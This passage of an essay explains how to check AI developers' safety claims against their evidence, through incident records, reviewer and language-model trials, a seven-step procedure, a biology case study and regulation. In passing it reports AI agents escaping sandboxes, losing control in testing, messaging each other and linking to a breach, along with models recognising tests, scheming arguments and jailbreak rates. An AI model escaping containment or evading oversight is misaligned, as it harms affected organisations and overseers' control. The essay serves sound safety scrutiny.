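The method also predicts only how often a model misbehaves, not how much harm it does. Even so, if a developer publishes such a forecast before release, readers can later check whether it was wrong. None of the four cases above began with a published forecast of this kind.

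### What incidents cannot show

All four cases come from OpenAI and are included because it published what it had missed. They don't show that OpenAI is the most dangerous developer, since a company that monitored less or kept its findings private would have supplied fewer examples. Known incidents also tend to be dramatic or to have a victim who noticed. A parent who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot, for example, may never find out, or may not tell anyone.

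Incident counts also usually lack a denominator. California says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is a rate of about 1% if there were 8,000 test runs, but about one in a million if there were 80 million. The count also doesn't distinguish an agent that posted a harmless file from one that broke into a hospital's records. Eighty incidents are enough to show that the Hugging Face breach wasn't an isolated accident, but not to calculate the risk of the next test.

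One incident does not refute a claim that the risk was low. If 20 developers each correctly estimate their yearly risk of a serious breach at 1%, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of them will have a breach in any given year, even though its estimate was correct.

The incident can still be strong evidence. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a breach at 1% a year, a critic puts it at 20%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. After a breach in the first year, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the critic. A breach would count even more against the developer's estimate if that estimate had been lower.

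Claims that something cannot happen, and bridging premises stated as general rules, are much easier to refute. A single escape refutes the claim that a sandbox keeps agents off the internet. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample to the premise that an update is fit to launch if it passes OpenAI's tests and pleases its users. Both cases show that an argument for safety was unsound, but not how much harm the system was going to do.

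A record without incidents may omit some that have not yet been discovered or disclosed, and this limitation applies to METR's reliance on months of uneventful use. OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, but the public record still showed nothing wrong in June, and OpenAI did not connect the agents' activity with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

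## Trials of reviewers and software that look for gaps in arguments

OpenAI discovered the gaps in its tests from how its models behaved afterwards. A reviewer might find such a gap earlier by reading the argument and noticing that the evidence supports only a narrower claim. To measure how often people or programs find these gaps, an experimenter needs a set of arguments whose faults are already known (a ground truth), so that they can count the faults a reviewer missed and the sound steps it wrongly flagged.

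False alarms can make a reviewer useless even if it misses few mismatches. Suppose a safety case has 100 steps, five of which contain a mismatch. A program that catches four of the five but also flags 20% of the sound steps raises 19 false alarms, so fewer than one in five of its warnings is correct.

### How far reviewers agree

Two people read industrial safety cases for Greenwell and colleagues, and each missed faults that the other had marked. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that this is partly to be expected, because one bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies. Graydon also proposes experiments in which volunteers review the same argument while researchers time them and count the faults they miss. Agreement between reviewers would be a weaker measure, because although very different answers show that some reviewers are wrong, reviewers who give similar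 answers could all be wrong.

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) measured agreement of this weaker kind on 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what flaw it described, where in the argument the flaw lay, and why it mattered. The table gives the reviewers' agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

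| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The reviewers agreed least on the reasons. This matters for finding mismatches between evidence and claims, because an objection that evidence doesn't support a claim is only as good as the reason given for it. The figure of −0.02 indicates agreement at about the level of chance, not systematic contradiction. The reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters (56%), but both gave most defeaters the top mark, so chance alone would have produced about 57%. Their marks give no sign that they shared a standard for a good reason.

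Rohlinger and his co-authors then trained a program on defeaters that the reviewers had mostly agreed about and tested it on the disputed ones. Its average F1 score against the two reviewers together was 0.84, which was easier to achieve than it sounds. For the cruise control's "why" marks, the reviewers had used only the top two marks, so a program that always gave the top mark would have matched at least one of them nearly every time. The trained program gave the top mark to 40 of 42 defeaters. Compared with each reviewer separately, it scored 0.43 and 0.49.

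The reviewers in this study judged whether GPT-4's objections were specific and reasonable, but no one had to find a flaw. Their judgments don't establish how many of the objections were correct or what GPT-4 overlooked.

### What a proof checker accepts

Some engineers have hoped to avoid human disagreement by translating safety arguments into symbols and letting a computer check them. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed this and found no substantial evidence in any of them that it improves safety arguments.

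A computer can find formal fallacies, which can be detected even if meaningless symbols replace all the words. Examples are circular arguments and affirming the consequent, the error in the earlier argument from a refusal score to safety. Informal fallacies depend on what the words mean, so a formal check misses them. Graydon gives a small program with three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and a thing is next to whatever its kind is next to. The program validly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river, but it doesn't detect that "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the side of a stream in the second.

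Irrelevance gets past a proof checker just as easily. The checker will reject a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises, but the author can then add a rule that makes it follow. Graydon's example is a rule that software meets its deadlines if engineers have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests. The chatbot's developer could similarly add

*refused 99% of the benchmark* implies *keeps harm within the limit*

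This is the developer's missing bridging premise in symbols, and the checker would accept it whether or not it is true.

By Graydon's count, Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of fallacy in the three safety cases they examined, and none was strictly formal. Formal checking might therefore have found little in those documents, and might have made them unreadable to managers and others who never learned symbolic logic.

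### Six fallacies in predicate logic

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, tried to give a program some access to meaning. Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which boxes contain claims and circles contain evidence. Ordinary software can check that the shapes connect properly but treats the sentences inside them as blanks. Yuan and his co-authors replaced each sentence with an expression in predicate logic, built from a fixed vocabulary. Constants name things such as systems and standards, functions pick out their parts or properties, and predicates make statements about them. "The process of system x meets standard y" becomes

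meetStandard(processOf(system(x)), standard(y))

The program can then search for suspicious patterns.

| Fallacy | How the program would detect or prevent it |
|---|---|
| Appeal to improper authority | It looks up whether the cited standard applies to that field |
| Fallacious use of language | Words such as "safe" and "reliable" have separate symbols, so an author can't swap them |
| Faulty analogy | It finds a claim that one system is safe because it resembles another, with no claim that the differences are minor |
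| Circular argument | It finds the conclusion among its own supporting claims |
| Fallacious composition | It finds a claim that the whole is safe because its parts are, with no claim about how they interact |
| Confusing necessary and sufficient conditions | It finds "safe under this condition" used as proof of "safe" |

The last pattern covers part of the mismatch. If someone encodes the chatbot's result as "refuses harmful requests, on condition that they come from the benchmark", a program could flag the next line if it omits the condition. It could also flag a dropped limit on time, setting or configuration, provided that whoever encoded the result had noticed the limit and included it.

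When an argument shifts from refusing requests to preventing harm, the gap is harder to catch because one predicate replaces another, and whether the first supports the second depends on facts about the world that the vocabulary doesn't contain. Yuan and his co-authors leave "drawing the wrong conclusion", "using the wrong reasons" and red herrings to future work. The six fallacies they cover account for only 12 of the 45 that Greenwell and colleagues counted.

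Two of the tests are also easy to satisfy without improving the argument. If the program flags an argument for fallacious composition, the author can clear the flag by adding a claim that the parts don't interact, whether or not that claim is true.

Yuan and colleagues added fallacy detection to an existing review tool but admit that they had not adequately evaluated it. They suggest trying it on the cases that Greenwell and colleagues had marked, which would provide a rough ground truth. One of those cases, the European airspace study, was the source of their vocabulary, so the other two would make a fairer test.

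Someone also has to translate every sentence into formal logic before software can look for fallacies in it. *NL2FOL* (Lalwani, Chopra and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to translate prose into first-order logic. This could save a great deal of work, but the software then checks the translation instead of the original. If the model gives "safe" the same symbol in two places where the author meant different things, the software will miss the equivocation.

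### Language models that write objections

Language models can also criticise an argument directly, without symbols. In a NASA review, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works that proposed using language models to write, attack or formalise safety arguments. Only eight described any study of how well this worked.

In four of the works, researchers quizzed a model about the notation, for example by asking how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them is very different from judging an argument. Citing such a quiz as proof that a model can review safety cases repeats the mistake of the chatbot's developer.

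Six works used a better test, in which the model had to reproduce something people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors compared its answers with an existing list. The model fully matched more than half of the defeaters on the list. The list was an imperfect ground truth because it covered only objections people had already found, so a good new objection would not have counted as a match.

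Graydon and Lehman add that the examples were small, came from academic papers and were published before the models finished training, so a model might have been recalling the answers. They conclude that nobody had shown an ability that extends to full safety arguments. They also ask whether a printed checklist of common defeaters would help human reviewers just as much, which would be easy to test.

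### Language models as judges of safety cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four whole published assurance cases from medicine, cars and computing. They supplied the cases, which were in Goal Structuring Notation, as structured text. The models judged each case on four criteria from the notation's standard: whether a reader can follow the argument, whether its structure is correct, whether its wording is complete and clear, and whether its premises are good enough to support its conclusions. A reviewer should notice a mismatch when applying the last criterion, called "argument criticism and defeat".

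The researchers tried three kinds of prompt: one that described the task, one that added step-by-step instructions, and one that also included an example of a finished review. They ran each combination five times and collected 960 reviews.

The four models gave the cases average scores between 2.5 and 3.75, where 1 is perfect and 5 is totally flawed. Agreement among the models ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, about what chance would produce. The models therefore did not agree on which cases were better, and the averages don't show a consensus that the cases were mediocre.

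One of the researchers worked out guidelines with a colleague and then rated all the reviews. The table shows how useful the reviews were with the fullest prompt. Lower ratings are better, and 5 means not useful.

| Model | Checking structure | Criticising the argument |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.35 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.50 | 3.55 |

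Three of the four models were clearly more useful on structure than on the argument itself. The criticisms of the argument still scored between 1.1 and 1.3 for informativeness, which is close to perfect, so a review can be detailed without helping the person who has to fix the argument. Formal checkers are also weaker on the argument than on structure, and unlike language models, they can't read the sentences.

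In the safety case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged that the claim "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no support, and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. Missing support is much easier to spot than evidence for the wrong claim. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap but also wrongly reported that the claim about underinfusion had no support. The two claims had the same label, which seems to have caused this error.

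DeepSeek-R1 came closer to finding a mismatch in the safety case for Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. The safety case cited one set of operational test logs as evidence for two claims, and the model objected that the logs might not cover both design and operation. It also ignored the notation the prompt specified for defeaters. The objection is sensible, but it only establishes that the evidence would be inadequate if it were incomplete, which is true of any evidence. DeepSeek-R1 hadn't seen the logs, and the researchers report that models often criticised documents they had no access to. A reviewer who hasn't seen the test report can seldom tell whether it supports the claim.

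The researchers had no ground truth for the quality of the arguments, which they attribute to companies keeping such material private, so they couldn't calculate how many flaws the models missed. They knew that some cases contained duplicate labels. The models consistently found at least half of these, but a very short program could find them all. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer ones can do. Settling whether newer models can detect a mismatch would still require cases with known flaws.

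### Collecting claims from published documents

Comparing claims with evidence across hundreds of system cards requires extracting the claims first. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of published claims about compressed language models, used AI agents for a similar extraction. The first pass produced 13 entries, and the second produced 17 claims and six exclusions. People reconciled the two and kept 17 claims, so the first pass had missed at least four of them.

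The audit used agents instead of human readers, so it has no separate list made by hand, and a claim that both passes missed could still be missing. In the first pass, some entries also came from a summary of the source instead of its text. This would be a serious problem in a search for mismatches, because a summary may omit the limits that separate a narrow claim from a broad one.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a more ambitious tool for research on the inner workings of AI models. Agents would trace the assumptions and evidence that each claim depends on, and people would check the results for links the agents invented. If the tool worked on system cards, it could show readers which test a safety claim ultimately rests on. The paper illustrates the idea with a simple example but does not measure a detection rate.

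Anthropic accepted the criticisms that Claude Mythos 5 made of its August risk report, but that doesn't reveal how many faults the model missed.

### Recording a mismatch on a Defeater Card

A reviewer who finds a gap also has to describe it well enough for others to act on it. Many published defeaters amount to little more than "unless it doesn't work", according to *Defeater Cards*. The paper draws on 46 earlier works to present a form for recording what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who found it, when and where it applies, and how the developer will respond. A mismatch belongs in the "Rationale" field, and several other fields help make the objection precise. For the imaginary chatbot, a reviewer might complete them like this.

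| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected node | "The product refuses about 99% of the harmful requests that the public sends" |
| Rationale | The test used 1,000 fixed requests, each put once, but the claim covers every request, including repeated ones |
| Underlying assumptions | Some people will rephrase a request after a refusal |
| Operational context | Long conversations with members of the public |
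| Monitoring and mitigation | Test complete conversations before release, and sample real ones afterwards |
| Residual risks | Methods of persuasion that the testers haven't thought of |

The "Underlying assumptions" field is where reviewers state their own premises, so that the developer has something specific to dispute. A reviewer who can't fill it in may have a weak objection.

The researchers tried the form on a drone and on a system of programmed molecules, and published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They have not run a user study, so nobody knows whether people who use the form find more mismatches than people who don't.

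Their own drone card shows that a completed form can still contain a gap. The defeater is that the drone's sensors may disagree about obstacles, for example because of radar clutter or a partly hidden object. The proposed remedy, which stops the camera from pointing too near the sun, would not address radar clutter. The researchers also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills in many cards about trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Counting cards would therefore be a poor way to judge how well a safety case has been examined.

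### Eighteen defeaters and one shared method

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of defeaters that shows what such a record looks like for an AI safety case. A small team spent 12 weeks playing the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary company that builds robots to work beside people. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and the team considered relying on Google DeepMind's argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

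Even if that argument had been sound for DeepMind, it would have supported the wrong conclusion for RobotCorp. DeepMind had made it for the model's use inside Google, under Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. DeepMind's reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

The team listed 18 defeaters for its own draft safety case, which still contained DeepMind's argument as one branch. Five of the defeaters directly concern whether the evidence fits the claim.

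| No. | Defeater | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | The tests of situational awareness are narrow and may measure the ability to act as an agent instead | Moderate |
| 12 | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour | High for this branch |
| 13 | The claims about stealth and situational awareness rest on the same proxy method, not on independent tests | High |
| 15 | Tools, memory and accumulated context might give the product a stealth that the tested model lacked | High |
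| 16 | Nobody derived the target of 1 in 10,000 in the top-level claim | Moderate |

All five were still open when the trial ended. Number 13 matters because we earlier assumed that the two claims were independent, which gave us 99% confidence that at least one was true. Suppose we are still 90% sure of each, but half of the doubt about each comes from the method they share. Because a fault in that method would make both claims false, our confidence that at least one is true would fall to about 95%, even though neither test had changed. The chance that both are false would rise from 1% to about 5%.

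The team also listed the simplifications its argument relied on and asked whether each was true enough for the decision. One simplification was that stealth in an AI system resembles stealth in a person. This method searches directly for bridging premises, and it could help reviewers notice simplifications they would otherwise overlook because everyone in the field makes them.

Because of the problems it found, the team narrowed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence. An incomplete safety case can reasonably support that smaller step.

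The trial measured whether a team could apply the method, and the team judged that it could. The trial had no ground truth, and some of the defeaters came from the earlier review of DeepMind's case, so the results don't show how many the method would find from scratch. The researchers also designed tests of whether the person approving a system can explain the safety argument, challenge it and predict what would follow from it, but never gave them to anyone. Preparing the tests led team members to admit gaps in their own understanding of an argument they had helped to write.

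## How to check a report for the mismatch

One person can look for a mismatch in a report in an afternoon, without a review team or special software. The procedure below combines methods from logic, safety engineering and outside reviews of AI companies. Nobody has tested whether it helps readers find more mismatches.

### Seven steps

1. Copy the top-level claim word for word. Beside it, write which system it covers, who will use that system, in what setting, for how long, and how much harm the developer considers acceptable. Leave a blank for anything the developer doesn't state. Buhl and colleagues put most of these items in a safety case's scope, and Aristotle's definition of a refutation explains why the exact words matter.
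2. For each piece of evidence, write the strongest claim it would support if it were the only evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did something similar with Google DeepMind's tests.
3. List the differences between each narrow claim and the top-level claim. The table for the imaginary chatbot can serve as a checklist: property, configuration, users, setting, scale, time and severity.
4. For each difference, write the bridging premise that the argument needs and the evidence the developer gives for it. Assurance engineers write these premises out as side-claims.
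5. Ask what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. This comes from STREAM, the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three company reports.
6. Look for a counterexample, meaning a realistic situation in which all the evidence is accurate and the conclusion is false. Logicians and reviewers who write counter-cases both work this way.
7. Rewrite the conclusion so that the evidence supports it, or name the evidence that would support the original. The team playing RobotCorp narrowed its decision in this way.

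### Reading a report fairly

The easiest way to find a mismatch that isn't there is to overstate the developer's claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, and four of them are claims that Astra is better in some respect than earlier models. "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" could be true even if both models were dangerous, so evidence comparing the two is enough to support it. There is a mismatch only if OpenAI uses the comparison as its reason for thinking the release is safe.

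Some differences between testing and deployment can make a product look less safe than it is. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that protect the product. It also built its main set of test conversations around cases that existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Both choices probably have this effect. At step 3, it therefore helps to note whether each difference makes the product look safer or less safe.

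Comparisons between models can also mislead, because prompts chosen for working on older models will make a new one look safer even if it has just as many weaknesses elsewhere. On a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold. But according to OpenAI's card, attacker programs instructed to defeat earlier models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts. If the 91.5% comes from prompts of this kind, some of the improvement may reflect how OpenAI chose them.

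Half the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned those attacks. But that attacker seems to have had the same instructions to defeat earlier models, so the doubt about selection remains. A second test addresses that doubt better because its attackers respond to Astra's own answers over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models on that test as well.

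A system that scores very high per query can still be likely to fail at least once over many queries. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document to redirect an agent) rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which leaves a failure rate of 0.21% per query. If an agent faced 1,000 such attacks, and each independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 88%. To make a claim about a year's use, the developer would also have to estimate how many attacks an agent will face and how much damage a successful one does.

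Readers should also treat variants of a model with different safeguards as different systems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of several variants of OpenAI's next flagship model, all built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. On a benchmark of requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, an early variant without the separate classifiers rarely refused, while the variants with the product's full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. At the start of the assessment, the claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" was therefore true of the product but mostly false of the variant without the classifiers. A reader who wrote only "GPT-6.2 Astra" at step 1 would have missed this difference.

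In step 5, you may find a bad result that changed nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether the model can run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated. That is fair, since a high score on an easy test doesn't prove a dangerous ability. But a claim that the model lacks the ability would need other evidence.

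### Biology in the Claude Fable 5.2 system card

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards for biology and hacking, while Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations it has vetted.

Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the September card for the 5.1 models, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the biology section of the new card at length and agrees with the decision.

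#### The claim

One of the two claims to copy is the deployment-safety claim. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credits Fable's strong safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users". This sentence identifies the system and the users but gives no period or acceptable amount of harm, so those spaces stay blank.

The biology section concerns a narrower claim about ability. In September, Anthropic judged that the 5.1 model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent", and it reached the same conclusion about 5.2. Checking this claim first makes sense because the section's evidence was meant to settle it.

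#### The evidence

Participants used Mythos 5.2 to write reports on one of two scenarios, about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. They seem to have had 16 hours. Graders then scored the reports. Mowshowitz quotes the figures below from the card.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports alone | Effect on the CB-2 claim |
|---|---|---|
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Graders doubted that any of these plans would work as written | Supports it |
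| The model cited papers of shallow relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were | It made these errors of judgement on these tasks | Supports it |
| Graders thought that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Graders believed that the model saved a great deal of time, and more than Opus 5.5 had | Counts against it |
| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model | Most participants believed that they had depended on the model | Counts against it |
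| Teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools | The scores may understate what the model can do | Weakens the support from low scores |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures that make its conclusion harder to defend. At eight hours a day, the graders' estimate of 15 days is 120 hours, seven and a half times as long as the participants had. That estimate may be wrong, and METR's doubts about whether people can judge how AI affects their work also apply to the participants. But the exercise doesn't suggest that the model was of little use.

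#### The bridging premises

Anthropic needs at least four premises to get from this exercise to the claim that the model falls short of CB-2.

| Difference | Bridging premise | Evidence on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| A low feasibility score is not the same as being unable to replace an expert | A model that could replace a rare expert would have helped some team score above 3 | Partly argued, because Anthropic links the reports' weaknesses to poor judgement |
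| The scenarios were about bacteriophages and rare earths, not weapons | The model would be no more useful to people developing a weapon | A comparison of earlier models on both kinds of task could support it |
| Participants had hours, while a weapons programme could have months | More time would not make up for the model's errors | A longer exercise could support it |
| Participants struggled with the tools | A determined group would get no more out of the model | The reported trouble counts against it |

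The feasibility premise is the best supported. A rare expert is valuable largely because she knows which ideas are new and which details matter, and Anthropic found the model poor at both. This is a better argument than a low score alone because it explains the score by the model's weakness in the ability at issue.

Anthropic also acknowledged that trouble with the tools was "not necessarily attributable to model capability", so its low scores may not mean the model lacks the capability. Better software could remove the trouble without any change to the model, perhaps within months.

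#### What would have changed the conclusion?

Mowshowitz wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The exercise produced a feasibility score and an estimate of time saved, among other measures, but readers can't tell from the results whether a feasibility score of 5 or an estimate of 30 working days would have been enough. He describes the usual procedure as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by overall impression. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, but he isn't convinced that it will give warning before a model becomes dangerous.

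The estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports illustrates his worry. It rose from 8.4 to 15 working days, a factor of about 1.8. If each of the next five models raised it by the same factor, it would reach about 270 working days, more than a working year, though no single model would have looked like a great leap from the one before. Graders' estimates may not grow this way, but with a limit stated in advance, Anthropic and its readers would know when small increases had added up to a large one.

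#### A counterexample

A well-funded group might have competent biologists but lack the rare expert it needs. It could work with the model for six months, fix the problems with the tools, and test the model's suggestions in a laboratory, discarding those that fail. Even if the model's judgement were as poor as the graders found, the group might succeed at something it could otherwise have done only with the expert. The claim that the model can't replace rare experts would then be false, even though every figure from the exercise was accurate.

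It's hard to judge how realistic this is. In the randomised trial, novices with AI did no better at completing the central laboratory tasks than those without it. That is some reason for doubt, but the trial tested mid-2025 models on people with little or no experience. Anthropic could reply that laboratory work is too slow and expensive to compensate for poor judgement, or that such a group would still lack other things it needs. Either reply could be right, but both need evidence from outside this exercise.

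#### A version that matches the evidence

Anthropic's summary of the exercise needs little change. It says that the results "suggest" the model is very good at supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but poorly calibrated about novelty and about which technical details matter. The mismatch arises when Anthropic moves from that summary to the threshold. A conclusion closer to the evidence might read:

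> In two 16-hour scenarios, no team using Claude Mythos 5.2 produced a report that graders rated above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged what was new or important. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. We take the low scores and the misjudgments as some evidence that the model cannot yet replace a rare expert on work of this length. We cannot tell from this exercise what a skilled group could do with the model over several months or with better tools. We would have reconsidered our decision if any report had scored 5 or more.

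The score of 5 is invented, and Anthropic would have to choose and defend its own. The exercise is relevant to the CB-2 claim but not enough to establish it, though the claim may well be true. In September, Anthropic already acknowledged some doubt by holding its judgement on the 5.1 model "with some uncertainty".

Proving that the model falls short of CB-2 would not justify giving Fable to everyone. Anthropic had already placed the 5.1 model at CB-1, so the argument for release depends on the safeguards. The relevant evidence would be how often skilled attackers get past them, how many such attackers Anthropic expects, and how long it expects the safeguards to hold. In the hacking section of the September card, Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. That wording fits a search that found nothing, but a reader still has to ask how thorough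 the search was.

Developers can also narrow a claim after publishing it. Six days after the GPT-6 Astra card appeared, OpenAI expanded the card's alignment section to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It added that readers should consider this result alongside the failures that remained, signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and the limits of monitoring.

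### What the law requires developers to justify

Of the three main sets of rules, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring bridging premises. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what safety margin they have allowed. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is much the same as step 5.

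A developer could still leave a mismatch in place. Under the Code, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can define them by what a model can do. A report might show that a model is below some level of ability without showing that models below that level are safe to release. Developers are also supposed to justify their criteria under the Code, so such a report ought to fail, but someone at the AI Office has to notice the gap and object.

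Members of the public usually can't do this, because the full report is confidential. Developers publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. A company's public system card could therefore contain a mismatch that its confidential report resolves. The Code's duties also cover only systemic risks, such as weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, so an ordinary error such as a wrong drug dose would normally fall outside them.

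California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. SB 53 doesn't require them to show that the results justify the release.

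The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the imaginary chatbot's developer were large enough to be covered, it could comply by summarising its assessments accurately and drawing no conclusion from them. If it added that the chatbot posed no catastrophic risk because it had refused 99% of a list of requests, a court might have to decide whether a reasonable developer could have believed that. The exception could cover the mismatch if the developer's belief was honest and reasonable.

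The duty to follow a published framework may be more demanding. A developer that promises in its framework to give an explicit argument for each release is legally required to do so, though a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Anthropic uses one compliance framework to meet its obligations under both SB 53 and the European Code.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it doesn't yet require developers to justify anything. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legal question would then have been whether the release was safe, and a good argument for some other conclusion would not have been a defence. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the act close to California's law. A developer will probably be able to comply with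 it even if its report proves a narrower claim than deployment safety.

### Is full justification too slow, or too revealing?

Developers can object that they don't have time for all this. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 69 days after it published the card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. The RobotCorp trial took 84 days and left important doubts unresolved. A developer that had to complete a safety case like that before each release would fall behind its competitors, who might be less careful. Delay can also reduce safety if the new model is better behaved than the one people are using in the meantime.

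That is a serious objection to demanding conclusive evidence before every release, but a weak one to demanding accurate conclusions, because narrowing a claim takes very little time. A developer in a hurry can state what it has and hasn't shown, then defend the release on that basis. It may find the release harder to defend this way, though the difficulty existed before the claim was reworded.

Developers also don't have to rewrite the whole argument for each model. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. One of them, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a bridging premise that readers can see and dispute. The September card has a section on how the 5.1 model changed those claims and the core argument. Updating an argument is much quicker than writing a new one, but the developer has to check that the old premises still hold.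 For example, a premise about how long an agent can work without help may become false within one or two releases.

Outside testing can also be quick. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. In those 18 days, SecureBio found the missing refusals and OpenAI corrected them. The assessment covered only biological risks and was far from a full justification, but it shows that outsiders can examine an important premise in time for a release.

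Some of the regressions these checks would look for are recent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI disclosed a regression in jailbreak resistance and said it had adjusted the models' refusals in response. A developer that reused its September claim about Astra's robustness without testing the new models would have relied on outdated evidence.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. Attackers could use a list of successful jailbreaks or a description of what a filter misses. Test questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Competitors could learn about unreleased products. If a threshold is published, a developer might even stop improving its tests once a model scores just below it.

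Bridging premises are usually much less sensitive than the evidence for them. An attacker learns nothing useful from the statement that 16 hours of work is a good guide to what a group could do in six months. The developer can publish the premise, remove the dangerous details and mark the cuts. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security, but generally requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why. A reviewer with confidential access can examine the removed material, as METR did when it graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its conclusions.

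Some premises are dangerous to publish, such as the premise that no attacker will discover a particular weakness in a filter. Even with confidential review, the public then has to trust the reviewer, and a reader at step 4 can record only that someone independent has examined a premise she can't see. How much that review should reassure her depends on whether the reviewer was free to publish an unfavourable verdict.

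A developer might also fear that being open will draw more criticism, since Google DeepMind's explicit safety case gave reviewers far more to criticise than a page of scores would have. Readers can reduce this unfairness by judging an unstated premise at least as harshly as a stated one with weak support.
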